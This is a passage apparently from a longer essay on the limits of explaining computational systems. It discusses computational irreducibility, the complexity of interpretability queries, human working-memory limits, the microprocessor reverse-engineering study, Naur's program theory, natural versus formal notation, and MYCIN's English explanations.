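Even a complete and very short description may be of little help in predicting what a system will do. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, studied this with *cellular automata*, programs that repeatedly update a row of cells according to a fixed rule. Each cell holds 0 or 1. In the automaton called Rule 30, we look at a cell and its right-hand neighbor. If both are 0, the cell's next value is that of its left-hand neighbor. Otherwise, it is the opposite of the left-hand neighbor's value. Starting with a single 1 in a row of 0s, the first five rows are:

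```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The left edge of Rule 30's pattern soon becomes regular, but the middle column (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, ...) looks random. Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can find its state after many steps much faster than carrying out the steps. He proposed that Rule 30 is irreducible based on its behavior in experiments, but he had no proof. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* recounts his broader suggestion that irreducible systems in nature are the root of our apparent inability to model and understand complex systems.

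Unlike a random function, Rule 30 has very low Kolmogorov complexity. The rule fits in two sentences, and anyone can explain a single step by citing it. But if Rule 30 is computationally irreducible, the only way to account for the millionth value in the middle column is to work through about a million rows, so the trace is the shortest derivation available.

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld reply, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, that people usually want only approximate, large-scale information. They *coarse-grain* an automaton by grouping neighboring cells into blocks and replacing each block with one new cell. They then look for a rule that keeps the new cells in step with the original automaton. If that rule is simple, it predicts the large-scale pattern without the details. They managed this for automata in every class of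 Wolfram's classification, and found that an irreducible process can be predictable at the coarser level. For example, according to *Prediction* (2010), Rule 110 is known to be irreducible but became relatively simple and predictable when coarse-grained.

The gas law works in a similar way. But somebody has to find a suitable coarse-graining for each system, and success with Rule 110 doesn't guarantee success with Rule 30. We also can't use a coarse description to answer questions about the details it leaves out. For example, we may be able to predict that a language model will refuse a request but not how it will word the refusal. Most people who ask for an explanation would probably care more about whether the model refuses than about the wording.

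### The cost of finding an explanation

A short explanation may exist but take too long to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how much computing it takes to answer questions about a model's decisions. Its example is a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers. The editor might tell a rejected author the smallest *change* that would have reversed the decision, such as a better motivation and two fewer formulas. Or the editor might give a *sufficient reason*, a set of facts that settles the outcome whatever else is in the paper, such as that it had more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points.

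Barceló and colleagues compare three kinds of model with yes/no inputs. Decision diagrams are flowcharts of yes/no questions in which no path repeats a question. Perceptrons add up weighted inputs and compare the sum with a threshold. Multilayer perceptrons are neural networks with layers of nodes between the input and the output.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
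|---|---|---|---|
| Can a change of at most k inputs reverse the decision? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | easy | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Is this proposed reason really sufficient? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a yes? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

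A problem is "easy" if a known method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample. The #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, which experts believe is even harder.

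Multilayer networks are worst or tied for worst on every question, which agrees with the common view that they are harder to interpret. Neither of the two simpler kinds of model is better overall. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right measure of interpretability, since most definitions of interpretability depend on people. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends this approach from single decisions to whole models.

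Answering the question about the smallest change would give an explanation close to the one the CJEU suggested in the Austrian case. For a network with 20 yes/no inputs, a computer can try every change of up to three inputs in 1,350 runs. With 1,000 inputs and changes of up to ten, there are more than 10^23 possibilities, so a company would need a cleverer method or an approximate answer.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies similar questions about a network's internals. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's nodes, and it is *sufficient* if it reproduces the network's output alone. The whole network is always sufficient but useless as an explanation, so researchers look for small circuits. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of this search are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete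 problems. Using shallower networks doesn't generally help, and for many versions even finding a circuit close to the smallest is intractable.

More modest goals are achievable, such as finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit. This kind of circuit contains at least one node whose removal is known to break it, but may also contain unnecessary nodes. We can find one by removing nodes from the network one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last node back. This takes at most one run per node. A researcher then knows one node that matters, but perhaps little about the others.

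These are all worst-case results. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, every fast method fails on some networks, but those may not be the networks that training produces. Adolfi and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis is appropriate while we know so little about which cases are easy. They also think the problem is no easier in practice, as suggested by experiments in which existing methods found unfaithful circuits.

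### Hard to find, easier to check

We can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, however long it took to find. If someone claims that changing two facts would have reversed a decision, we can run the model once with those facts changed, even if we don't trust the program that found them. But that run doesn't show that two is the smallest number of changes that works. And checking a sufficient reason for a multilayer network is itself coNP-complete, so to confirm that two facts out of 20 settle the outcome, we may have to try all 262,144 combinations of the other 18.

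In *Scaling-up AI Systems*, Selman, Gomes and Williams are optimistic that people will often be able to understand machines that solve much harder problems than people can. In earlier work, they could often understand automated reasoning on problems with millions of variables through a few dozen *backdoor variables*, which the machine can report. They ask when a complex computation has a short *witness*, a piece of evidence that makes its answer easy to verify.

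Their example comes from a problem of Paul Erdős about sequences of +1s and −1s. If we take every second term, or every third, and so on, and add up the terms as we go, how long can all the running totals stay between −2 and +2? A computer found a sequence of 1,160 terms that does this. The sequence is a short witness that anyone can check with about 8,400 additions. No sequence of 1,161 terms works, but the computer's proof takes up 8 gigabytes. Selman and colleagues conjecture that there is a proof humans can understand. Terence Tao proved in 2015, in an ordinary written paper, that the totals must eventually exceed any limit, but his proof doesn't show that they pass 2 by the 1,161st term.

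### Understanding as a way to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove something about it. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

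The researchers found that the networks do this with *attention*, the part of a transformer that determines how much each item in the input counts. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to these weights, so it usually outputs the largest.

Gross and colleagues used this account to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and compared 102 strategies. Three of them show the pattern, with figures averaged over the networks:

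| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's division into separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof saves work by testing simpler inputs. For 5, 12, 60 and 33, it checks inputs that contain only 60, 33 and 5, or only 60, 33 and 12. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that is right on all such simpler inputs must also be right on the mixture. The shortest proof saves more work by grouping all sufficiently small numbers together and using the worst case for the whole group.

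More understanding went with shorter proofs. This suggests testing whether someone has understood a network by checking whether they can prove something about it with less work than trying every input. But the shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees, because they simplified the network's mechanism and had to allow for everything they left out. Among the short proofs that relied on the same simplification, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that fitted it better, so part of the weakening measures how faithful the explanation is.

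These networks had one layer and did one simple task, and Gross and colleagues say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, small deviations from the mechanism that follow no pattern they could identify. In practice these errors mostly cancel out or stay small. But anyone writing a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way, which in one case made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, people could have a short, correct account of what a network does and still need a very long calculation to guarantee how often it does it.

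## How much of a process a person can follow

Even the shortest of Gross and colleagues' proofs takes about two million arithmetic operations, far more than anyone would work through by hand. Premise 2 is that people's capacity to follow a system does not grow with the system. Experiments mostly support this, but they also suggest that the length of a process poorly predicts how hard it is to follow.

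### Four things at once

Psychologists have studied the limit most directly in *working memory*, which holds information while a person uses it. George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items, such as the digits 9 1 7 0 3 1 2. In 2001 Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* explains that Cowan was counting *chunks*, or meaningful groups of items. Someone who recognizes 911 and 007 can hold the twelve digits 911 007 101 123 as four chunks.

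The number of items a person can hold in mind also depends on the material. People can recall around eight digits and nearly six concrete words, but only one or two shaded cubes. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compares a four-unit model with a seven-unit one and describes how to measure the limit as still under debate. Both limits are far smaller than the number of lines in a million-line program.

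Remembering items is easier than working out how they affect each other. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how well people do the latter in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They gave 30 academic staff and graduate students bar graphs of made-up data and asked them to complete a verbal description of each graph. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. A three-way interaction adds a third variable that changes how much the preference differs between the two kinds of cake, and so on.

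Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction participants did no better than chance. The researchers compared each four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems that had about as many words and bars, so the amount of reading doesn't explain the drop. In the University of Queensland's press release about the study, *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a participant says of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back."

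The participants had experience reading such graphs, so the general public would probably do worse. The limit applies only to variables that a person has to consider together. Euclid's algorithm needs about 1,900 divisions for a typical pair of 1,000-digit numbers, but each division involves only two numbers and a remainder, so a patient person with enough paper could follow the whole run. A credit check described on a single page could be much harder to follow if the effect of income depended on age, in a way that depended on occupation, savings and region.

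Halford also said that if the world had five dimensions, we would not be able to understand it. I think this goes too far, because mathematicians work with spaces of any number of dimensions by writing equations that let them deal with a few dimensions at a time.

### Working through a model by hand

*Simulatability* is the degree to which a person, given a model or its explanation, can work out the model's output for a new input. Zachary Lipton discusses it in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* as one of three kinds of transparency. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In practice, the person must be able to go through every calculation, using the input and the parameters, in a reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human cognition is so limited that people's ideas of a reasonable time can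 differ by only a few orders of magnitude.

On Lipton's definition, whether a linear model or a neural network is interpretable depends on its size, although many researchers regard linear models as interpretable and neural networks as not. A *linear model* multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. At ten seconds per input, a person would need almost 14 hours to work through one with 5,000 inputs. A neural network with two inputs, three nodes in the middle and one output has only nine weights, and a person could work through it in a few minutes.

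A person can follow how a *decision tree*, a branching series of yes/no questions, reaches one result even when the whole tree is too large for anyone to follow. A full tree that is 20 questions deep contains 1,048,575 questions, but each applicant answers only 20 of them and can check her own result in minutes. Lipton therefore suggests distinguishing the size of the model from the amount of computation that one prediction takes.

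Lipton's second kind of transparency is *decomposability*, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. These meanings can mislead even in a small model. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immune systems. Someone who saw only a positive weight might conclude that vaccines cause flu. The third kind, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure, for example whether we can prove that it will settle on a single solution. We can prove this for linear models but not for modern neural networks.

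### When people can see the model

If people can simulate a model, they should also be able to catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its prediction. The predictions were identical in nearly every case, so any difference in people's behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

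People who could see how the two-input model worked were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Surprisingly, in the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, except among participants warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

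As with the faulty version of Euclid's algorithm, seeing the mechanism isn't enough to spot the mistake. People also need to know enough about apartments to realize that a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment isn't worth $350,000. The visible weights did help the researchers invent an apartment that the model would get wrong.

People shown the model with eight visible weights made the worst guesses about its predictions, worse even than people who saw no weights. Anyone with a calculator could have worked out the predictions exactly, but presumably most participants, who received a flat fee of $2.50 or less, didn't bother. The experiments are therefore limited evidence of how much people can follow, but they are realistic, since few people who use such a model at work would do the sums either. The participants were also members of the public using one kind of model for one task, and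 the researchers say experts might behave differently.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote rules about which meals and medicines suit aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, to check one, or to say whether changing one fact would change the answer.

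Each newly defined concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each extra line added only about one. Going from one new concept to five therefore added more time than going from two lines to ten. Repeating the same conditions in several rules had no significant effect. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had a name and its own definition than when the condition was written out wherever it applied, which the researchers had not expected.

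None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. The study also provides little evidence about people who can't follow such rules at all, because only 367 of the 900 people recruited remained in the analysis, and most of the others had been excluded for failing the practice questions.

The result about names is compatible with the research on chunks, which suggests that grouping things should help. People already know what 911 means, whereas Lage and colleagues' readers had to learn each concept for a single question and then discard it. A new term takes effort to learn, so it is worth learning only if the reader keeps using it.

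### Thinking that one understands

People are also poor judges of how much they have followed. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study by Rozenblit and Keil (2002) in which participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain.

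Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, and later studies also found it in experts and children. This may happen because people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while connecting a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio.

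Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one phenomenon can also expose people's illusion that they understand an unrelated one. The drop in their ratings of their own understanding may therefore partly reflect a general loss of confidence, and not only the discovery of a particular gap. Either way, asking people whether they understand a system is a poor test of whether they do. It is better to have them predict its output or explain a step, especially if the explanation they read was fluent.

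### A chip with every step recorded

The limits described so far are the reader's. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) investigated whether better data and standard methods of analysis could make up for them. They studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) that ran the Apple I and early video games. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring so exactly that a simulation could run real games and record the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

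Engineers already understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders made of simple logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording tested whether popular methods from neuroscience would recover any of this from the recordings.

The first test was to disable one transistor at a time and check whether *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* still started. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of 1,565 others made no difference. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Those transistors carry out basic operations, such as addition, that only one or two of the games needed while starting up, so it would be wrong to call one that stopped only *Donkey Kong* a "Donkey Kong transistor".

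Other methods produced equally convincing patterns. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although those transistors have no direct role in setting it. A method for finding the main patterns in all the activity picked out two real signals, the chip's clock and the switch between reading and writing memory, but neither explains how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording concluded that current methods may fail to produce a meaningful understanding of the brain, however much data neuroscientists collect. They recommended testing such methods on machines whose workings are known.

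Reactions to the paper were mixed. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some neuroscientists at a workshop said they'd had the same idea years earlier, and others accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains change as they learn, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and don't separate software from hardware. Anthony Zador thought most thoughtful people in the field already agreed with the paper's point.

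Sejnowski's objection is a good reason not to draw conclusions about brains from a chip. It matters less here because the chip is a computational system, and even a complete record of it didn't yield an explanation.

A more damaging criticism is that the experiments looked at the wrong level. The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) argues that a game is software and that a general-purpose chip should be tested on general abilities, such as adding or comparing numbers. Jonas and Kording partly agree, saying that disabling transistors might have told them more if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation.

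Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, objects instead that the researchers never tried controlling small parts of the chip directly. An experimenter could set the voltages on one transistor to learn what it does, then do the same with a handful to discover the logic gates, then move on to an adder. Together with the wiring diagram, these experiments might lead to a description that would satisfy an engineer. Benster adds that this would be harder in a brain, where nobody knows what the modules are.

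*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds to the study with a test of understanding. An account of a system is faithful if it lets someone predict the smallest change that would make the system behave in some other desired way. For the faulty version of Euclid's algorithm, the smallest change is to replace "b > 1" with "b ≠ 0". Someone who instead wrote a new program based on prime factors would also get correct answers, but would not have shown that they understood the old one.

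The researchers' methods lacked a good guess about the chip's structure. Jonas and Kording say that a hypothesis about the right structure would be reasonably easy to test. An engineer who suspects that a group of transistors is an adder can put in two numbers and check whether the output is their sum. But to form that hypothesis, the engineer has to know what an adder is and why a computer would need one.

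### How programmers follow large programs

Programmers have the same small working memory as everyone else, but they can understand systems far larger than this chip because chunks can contain other chunks. Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011), in *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory*, give the example of written text, in which paragraphs consist of phrases, phrases of words, words of letters, and letters of strokes.

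Programmers chunk code in the same way. A beginner reads Euclid's loop as four separate instructions, while an experienced programmer recognizes it as "GCD". The programmer can then use GCD as one step in a function that reduces fractions, and use that function as one step in another that adds them. If every chunk had four parts, the programmer would have to think about only four things at each level, and ten levels would cover 4^10, or 1,048,576, lines of code, about as many as the port of Bun added.

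This calculation is idealized, since nobody remembers a million lines. It also assumes that the parts of one chunk hardly interact with the parts of another. If they interact a lot, the programmer has to think about the parts of several chunks at once and soon reaches the limit that Halford and colleagues found. So premise 2 is true of what people can hold in mind at once, but how large a system they can understand depends on how cleanly it divides into chunks, and a trained network may not divide cleanly.

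### What a program's makers know

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that understanding a program takes more than reading it. Its programmers have what he called a *theory* of it, which lets them explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, why each piece is the way it is, and how best to change it to do something new. Naur held that this knowledge can't be completely written down, and that a program "dies" when the team with that knowledge breaks up, even if it keeps running.

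His main evidence came from work on a *compiler*, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it, and they had the annotated code, extensive documentation and the original group's advice. Even so, in several of their major proposals they did not use features that the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. Instead, they proposed patches that would have ruined its design. The original programmers saw the problem at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure.

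One case can't prove Naur's claim that a program's theory is impossible to write down, and Euclid's algorithm is a small counterexample. More than 2,000 years after its maker died, people can still learn from a page of text what it does and why each step is there, and then adapt it. The claim is more convincing for large programs, where the reasons for thousands of choices depend on one another and on circumstances that nobody thought to record. Good documentation helps a newcomer to such a program but probably doesn't replace working with someone who knows it.

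AI-written code makes this problem pressing, because there may be no such person. The port of Bun was a favorable case, because the engineers' theory of the Zig version still applied. When a language model designs a program from the start, a person may know what the program is for without knowing why any part of it is the way it is. When changes go in without human review, as many did at the company He and colleagues studied, perhaps nobody there worked out the reasons for them.

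A developer can ask the model why it wrote a line, but unless someone saved the record of the original work, a new session has to infer the reason from the code, as a newly hired programmer would. Having answers so easily available may also make developers overestimate what they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people tend to credit themselves with knowledge they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that such illusions will grow as access becomes easier. Before reviewers approve a change, a company could test their understanding with Rozenblit and Keil's method, by asking them to explain, without the AI's help, how the change works.

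## The case for natural language, and the case for formal notation

Reviewers who have to explain a change without the AI's help will probably use ordinary language, as most people do. But code, formulas, diagrams and pictures can also explain a computation, and each leaves out something different. A lender's rule for approving loans is small enough to show in several forms.

### One loan rule in five forms

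The rule uses an applicant's monthly income, her monthly debt payments, and the number of payments she missed in the past 12 months. As code, it looks like this:

```
function approve(income, debts, missed)
    if missed = 0
        limit := 0.40
    else
        limit := 0.20
    return debts ≤ limit × income
```

As a formula, the rule is to approve the loan if d ≤ (0.4 − 0.2m)y, where d is the applicant's debt payments, y is her income, and m is 1 if she missed a payment and 0 if she didn't. A decision tree first splits applicants by whether they missed a payment. Those who didn't are refused if their debt payments take up more than 40% of their income, and those who did are refused if they take up more than 20%.

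Suppose an applicant earns €2,000 a month, pays €600 towards debts and missed one payment. Her limit is €400, so the lender refuses her. The lender could show her a *heat map*, which colors each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. To make one, the lender could replace each of her three facts in turn with a typical value, and color the fact if the decision changes. If the typical applicant earns €3,000, pays €300 and has missed nothing, each replacement changes the decision, so all three facts get the same color.

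The lender could also write to her in English:

> We lend to people whose debts take up a small enough share of their income. The limit is 40%, or 20% for anyone who missed a payment in the past 12 months, because missed payments are often a sign that someone is already struggling. You missed a payment in March, and your debts take up 30% of your income. If you hadn't missed it, we would have lent you the money.

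| Form | What it states exactly | What it hides | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Which facts mattered to this decision, by one test | The limits, the direction of each effect, and the typical values used | Someone who can rerun the rule and knows those values |
| Decision tree | The outcome for every applicant | Why the lender asks these questions | Almost anyone with a calculator |
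| Code | Every step, including that debts of exactly 40% are acceptable | The purpose of the rule | A programmer |
| Formula | The outcome for every applicant, in one line | The purpose, and the order of the steps | Anyone who remembers school algebra |
| English paragraph | Both limits, her own facts, and one change that would have reversed the decision | Whether the stated reason is the lender's real one | The applicant can check her own facts, but needs the code to check the rest |

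The heat map is the least informative of the five. Any one of the three replacements would have gotten her the loan, but she might conclude from the map that she had to change everything. If the lender had used €2,500 as the typical income, the map would have left her income uncolored, and she couldn't have seen why.

None of the five forms settles whether "income" means income before or after tax. Code and formulas specify exactly what to do with a number, but not what the number refers to. Only the English paragraph gives a reason for the lower limit, but the lender could have made that reason up, and nobody could tell from the code.

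The example also favors the tree and the formula, because the rule has only three inputs. With thousands of inputs, neither would be easy to read.

### What ordinary language is good at

Part of the case for language comes from research on what people want from an explanation. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) draw on a review by Tim Miller, who found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. For example, someone might ask why a program labeled a photograph as an indigo bunting. If they expected a chickadee, the answer is that the bird is blue, but if they wonder why the program didn't label it as denim pants, the answer should mention wings and a beak.

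English can state such a contrast directly, as the lender's last sentence does. It can also state a purpose, which none of the other forms did without English comments.

People also expect an explanation to be selective. According to Weld and Bansal, psychologists have found that people prioritize causes that are necessary, recent or abnormal, and details that separate what happened from the alternative. But these preferences can mislead. Tania Lombrozo found that people preferred one-cause explanations to two-cause ones, even when the two causes together were more probable. Derek Koehler found that merely presenting an explanation for a claim made people think it more likely to be true. A short English paragraph may therefore satisfy a reader because it is simple, or just because it offers an explanation, even if it is wrong.

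Another advantage of language is that a writer can choose the level of detail. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives an example from the diagnosis of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A computer rule lists five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid, with numbers for how strongly each range counts for or against each type of infection. A medical expert put the rule into one sentence, saying that protein below 40 suggests a virus and protein above 100 suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. The expert also gave a more general version, that low protein suggests a short-term illness and high protein a severe or long-term one. The most general version was that an infection in these membranes stimulates protein production.

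Each version is easier to remember than the last. But the original rule has an entry for a protein level of 70, and none of the expert's sentences covers that case.

Language can also combine familiar words to describe something new. Weld and Bansal give the example of a room that is "full because all seats are occupied". A heat map could color every seat in the photograph, but it can't express "all". Weld and Bansal also point out that some features a network relies on, such as textures, may be hard to put into words, so an explanation may need to define new terms or include patches of the image.

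The 2021 conference talk *Natural language descriptions of deep features* argued that people often describe complex decision rules in words, while the tools for explaining neural networks were still mostly pictures and simplified models. As an alternative, it presented automatic descriptions of individual neurons in words.

But a heat map, unlike an explanation in words, can only highlight something that is in the image. Weld and Bansal describe a system that explained in English why it had identified a bird as a particular species, and some of its explanations mentioned details that weren't in the photograph.

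English is also easy to search, question and edit. A regulator could search a lender's letters for "missed a payment", and an applicant could reply to hers with a question. Editing helps less, because changing an explanation doesn't change the program. Weld and Bansal contrast this with a model that predicts pneumonia patients' risk of dying and graphs the effect of each fact. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk, probably because asthma patients get prompt and intensive treatment. A doctor who notices this can correct the model by setting the effect of asthma to zero on the graph, whereas deleting "asthma lowers the risk" from an English report would leave the model unchanged.

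### Dijkstra's objection

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) made the case for formal notation in a note, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He was responding to the proposal that people instruct computers in their native languages so that the machines would do more of the work. Dijkstra doubted that this would make life easier for people, because communicating takes work, and a poor choice of language can add to it for both the person and the machine.

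Dijkstra's main argument was that formal texts are very good at ruling out nonsense. A few simple rules determine which manipulations of symbols are legitimate, so anyone can check each step. He thought nonsense was almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language, and wrote that our native tongues feel natural because we can easily use them for "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

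For example, a bank might advertise that every one of its borrowers pays less than the bank's average rate. This is impossible, although it sounds like a good offer. If the borrowers' rates are r₁, r₂, ..., rₙ and their average is A, the bank is claiming that r₁ < A, r₂ < A, and so on. Adding up all n claims gives r₁ + r₂ + ... + rₙ < nA. But nA is the sum of the rates, by the definition of an average, so the bank has claimed that a number is smaller than itself. A schoolchild can follow these steps, and Dijkstra thought the great benefit of symbols was that they let children do what once took genius.

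An ordinary sentence can also have two meanings without the writer noticing. "We lend to people with no missed payments or small debts and a steady job" doesn't make clear whether someone with no missed payments also needs a job. A programming language has fixed rules for grouping "and" and "or", so the same condition in code has only one meaning.

Dijkstra also argued from history that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that the modern world could emerge only after people like Descartes and Leibniz had designed formal symbols. This account is very sweeping, and Euclid's proof about greatest common divisors offers evidence for both natural language and formal notation. Euclid wrote it in words that people can still follow, but it relies on an unproved assumption, and such gaps are easier to overlook in prose.

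Formal notation doesn't rule out every mistake, and Dijkstra acknowledged that a computer will carry out nonsensical instructions. For example, the faulty version of Euclid's algorithm breaks no rule of its programming language.

### Instructing a machine and explaining one

One reply to Dijkstra is that he was writing about instructions to machines, not explanations for people. An instruction has to settle every case that comes up, because the machine will do something in each one. An explanation can leave harmless details open, because the reader can use common sense or ask, and the exact rule is still in the code. The lender can write that debts must be "a small enough share" of income because nobody uses that phrase to process a loan.

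People now give computers instructions in English, and the port of Bun suggests that Dijkstra was too pessimistic about how useful this could be. But the ported code was still formal notation, and so was the test suite that Sumner mainly relied on to check it.

The reply is incomplete, because Dijkstra had also worried about readers. In an earlier comment on programming languages that resemble ordinary mathematics and plain English, he expected the familiar words to mislead someone who was checking a program and understood the problem but not programming. That person would probably be satisfied on recognizing the problem. Any explanation in plain English carries this risk, since recognizing the subject feels much like understanding the program.

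An explanation that someone will act on also has to be almost as precise as an instruction. If the lender's letter gave the limit as "around 40%", an applicant whose debts took up 41% of her income couldn't tell whether the lender had refused her by mistake. An engineer couldn't repair the rule from that phrase either.

The reply is weakest for neural networks. If the English account of the loan rule is vague, someone can look up the code. A network's weights are as exact as code, but nobody can read them, so experimenting on the network may be the only way to settle what a vague description means.

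### MYCIN's rules in English

The first large trial of English explanations came in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program developed by a group at Stanford University. MYCIN was an early *expert system*, a program that applies rules collected from human experts. It advised doctors on which organism was causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, recounts that Edward Shortliffe first added a command to display the rule MYCIN was using. He wanted it for finding bugs, so it showed the rule in LISP, the programming language the group used. The group then realized that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Almost ten years later, a survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for a program of this type.

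Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how the translation worked. The group built all the rules from about 60 basic functions, and wrote an English template with blanks for each one. MYCIN could then turn the LISP condition

```
(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)
```

into "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg", which refers to a laboratory test that sorts bacteria by how they take up a dye. New rules needed no new descriptions as long as their authors used the same functions. The method also kept the English consistent with the rule, whereas a programmer who writes explanations by hand may change the code and forget to change the text.

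Doctors could question MYCIN by typing WHY or HOW. In one consultation that Clancey reproduces, MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defenses against infection. The user types WHY, and the program replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient's immune system is suppressed. The user types WHY again, and it replies that this will help determine whether the patient has received steroids. After a third WHY, it explains that steroids would be evidence for certain bacteria, including *E. coli*, as the cause of the meningitis. HOW showed where a conclusion had come from. When one user asked how MYCIN knew the result of a gram stain, it answered "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

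These answers were faithful, because MYCIN produced them from the rules it used and a record of the consultation. They were also in English, so by the standards of most explanation systems they should have succeeded.

### Reasons that the rules left out

Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and found that the explanations helped students surprisingly little. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls puzzling over this rule soon after he joined the project. He knew what all the words meant, but not why the rule was correct.

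Doctors avoid giving children tetracycline because it binds to growing bone and permanently discolors their teeth. Neither the LISP rule nor its translation contained this reason. MYCIN could give the right advice without it, but a doctor might need it. If no other drug worked against a dangerous infection, the doctor would have to know the reason to weigh stained teeth against the child's life.

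Wallis and Shortliffe describe a similar omission. A rule in MYCIN recommended carbenicillin together with another type of antibiotic for some serious infections, but it did not include the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other.

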